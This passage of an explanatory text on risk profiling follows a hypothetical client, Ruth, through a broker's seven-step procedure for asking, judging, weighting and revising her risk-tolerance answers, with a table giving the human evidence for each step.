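In the model of Capponi and colleagues, clients tend to reduce the proportion of their money in shares during a downturn, just when the expected reward for risk is highest. Reducing that proportion lowers the risk-adjusted return more than an equal increase would raise it, so Capponi and colleagues suggest keeping it steady. Their argument is about returns, however, not how much loss Ruth can bear. If she has never owned shares before, the sale may be the first real evidence of how she reacts to a loss.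 A second sale in the next downturn would make it much more likely that her selling reflects a lasting preference.

### From first answer to later revision

The steps below combine these ideas for Ruth. Researchers have tested some of the steps on people, but no study described so far has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the broker does | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask | States the loss in dollars, shows the question before the options, and reverses the options in some questions | Showing pages in steps reduced contradictions in a Mexican survey panel |
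| 2. Judge the answer | Estimates the chance of carelessness from response time, consistency and the answer itself | Combined indices worked on conscripts who answered 60 questions, but five questions may be too few |
| 3. Weight it | Keeps both cases: a 70% chance of about 8.2 and a 30% chance that she could be any customer | Ulitzsch and colleagues weighted survey averages, not advice to individuals |
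| 4. Ask again if it is worth the cost | Repeats the question the next day in other words, and shows her any contradiction | Students resolved 46% of their contradictions, but the rule for when to ask has support only from theory and simulations |
| 5. Start small | Invests a tenth of the money at a level of about 5.8, and sets a date for review | None |
| 6. Show the profile | Gives the possible loss in dollars and invites a correction | None for risk profiles, and people often miss errors in related tasks |
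| 7. Revise | Updates both cases after new answers and orders, and gives less weight to those that follow a sharp market move | None, since Capponi and colleagues offer only a theoretical model |

Suppose at step 4 Ruth remembers the deposit for her flat and gives a rating of 4. The broker would conclude that her 9 was almost certainly careless. In fact it was hasty, which a model with only two cases can't represent, but the estimate still falls to about 4.3 before most of her money is in the market. Her reason matters too, because money she needs next spring belongs in safe assets whatever her rating.

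If she never replies, the broker must choose at the review date between staying cautious and moving up towards the weighted estimate. For someone saving for retirement, the returns lost by staying cautious would soon favour moving up. That would be a mistake for Ruth, whose deposit the broker would not know about, so it should at least find out when she needs the money before it takes more risk.
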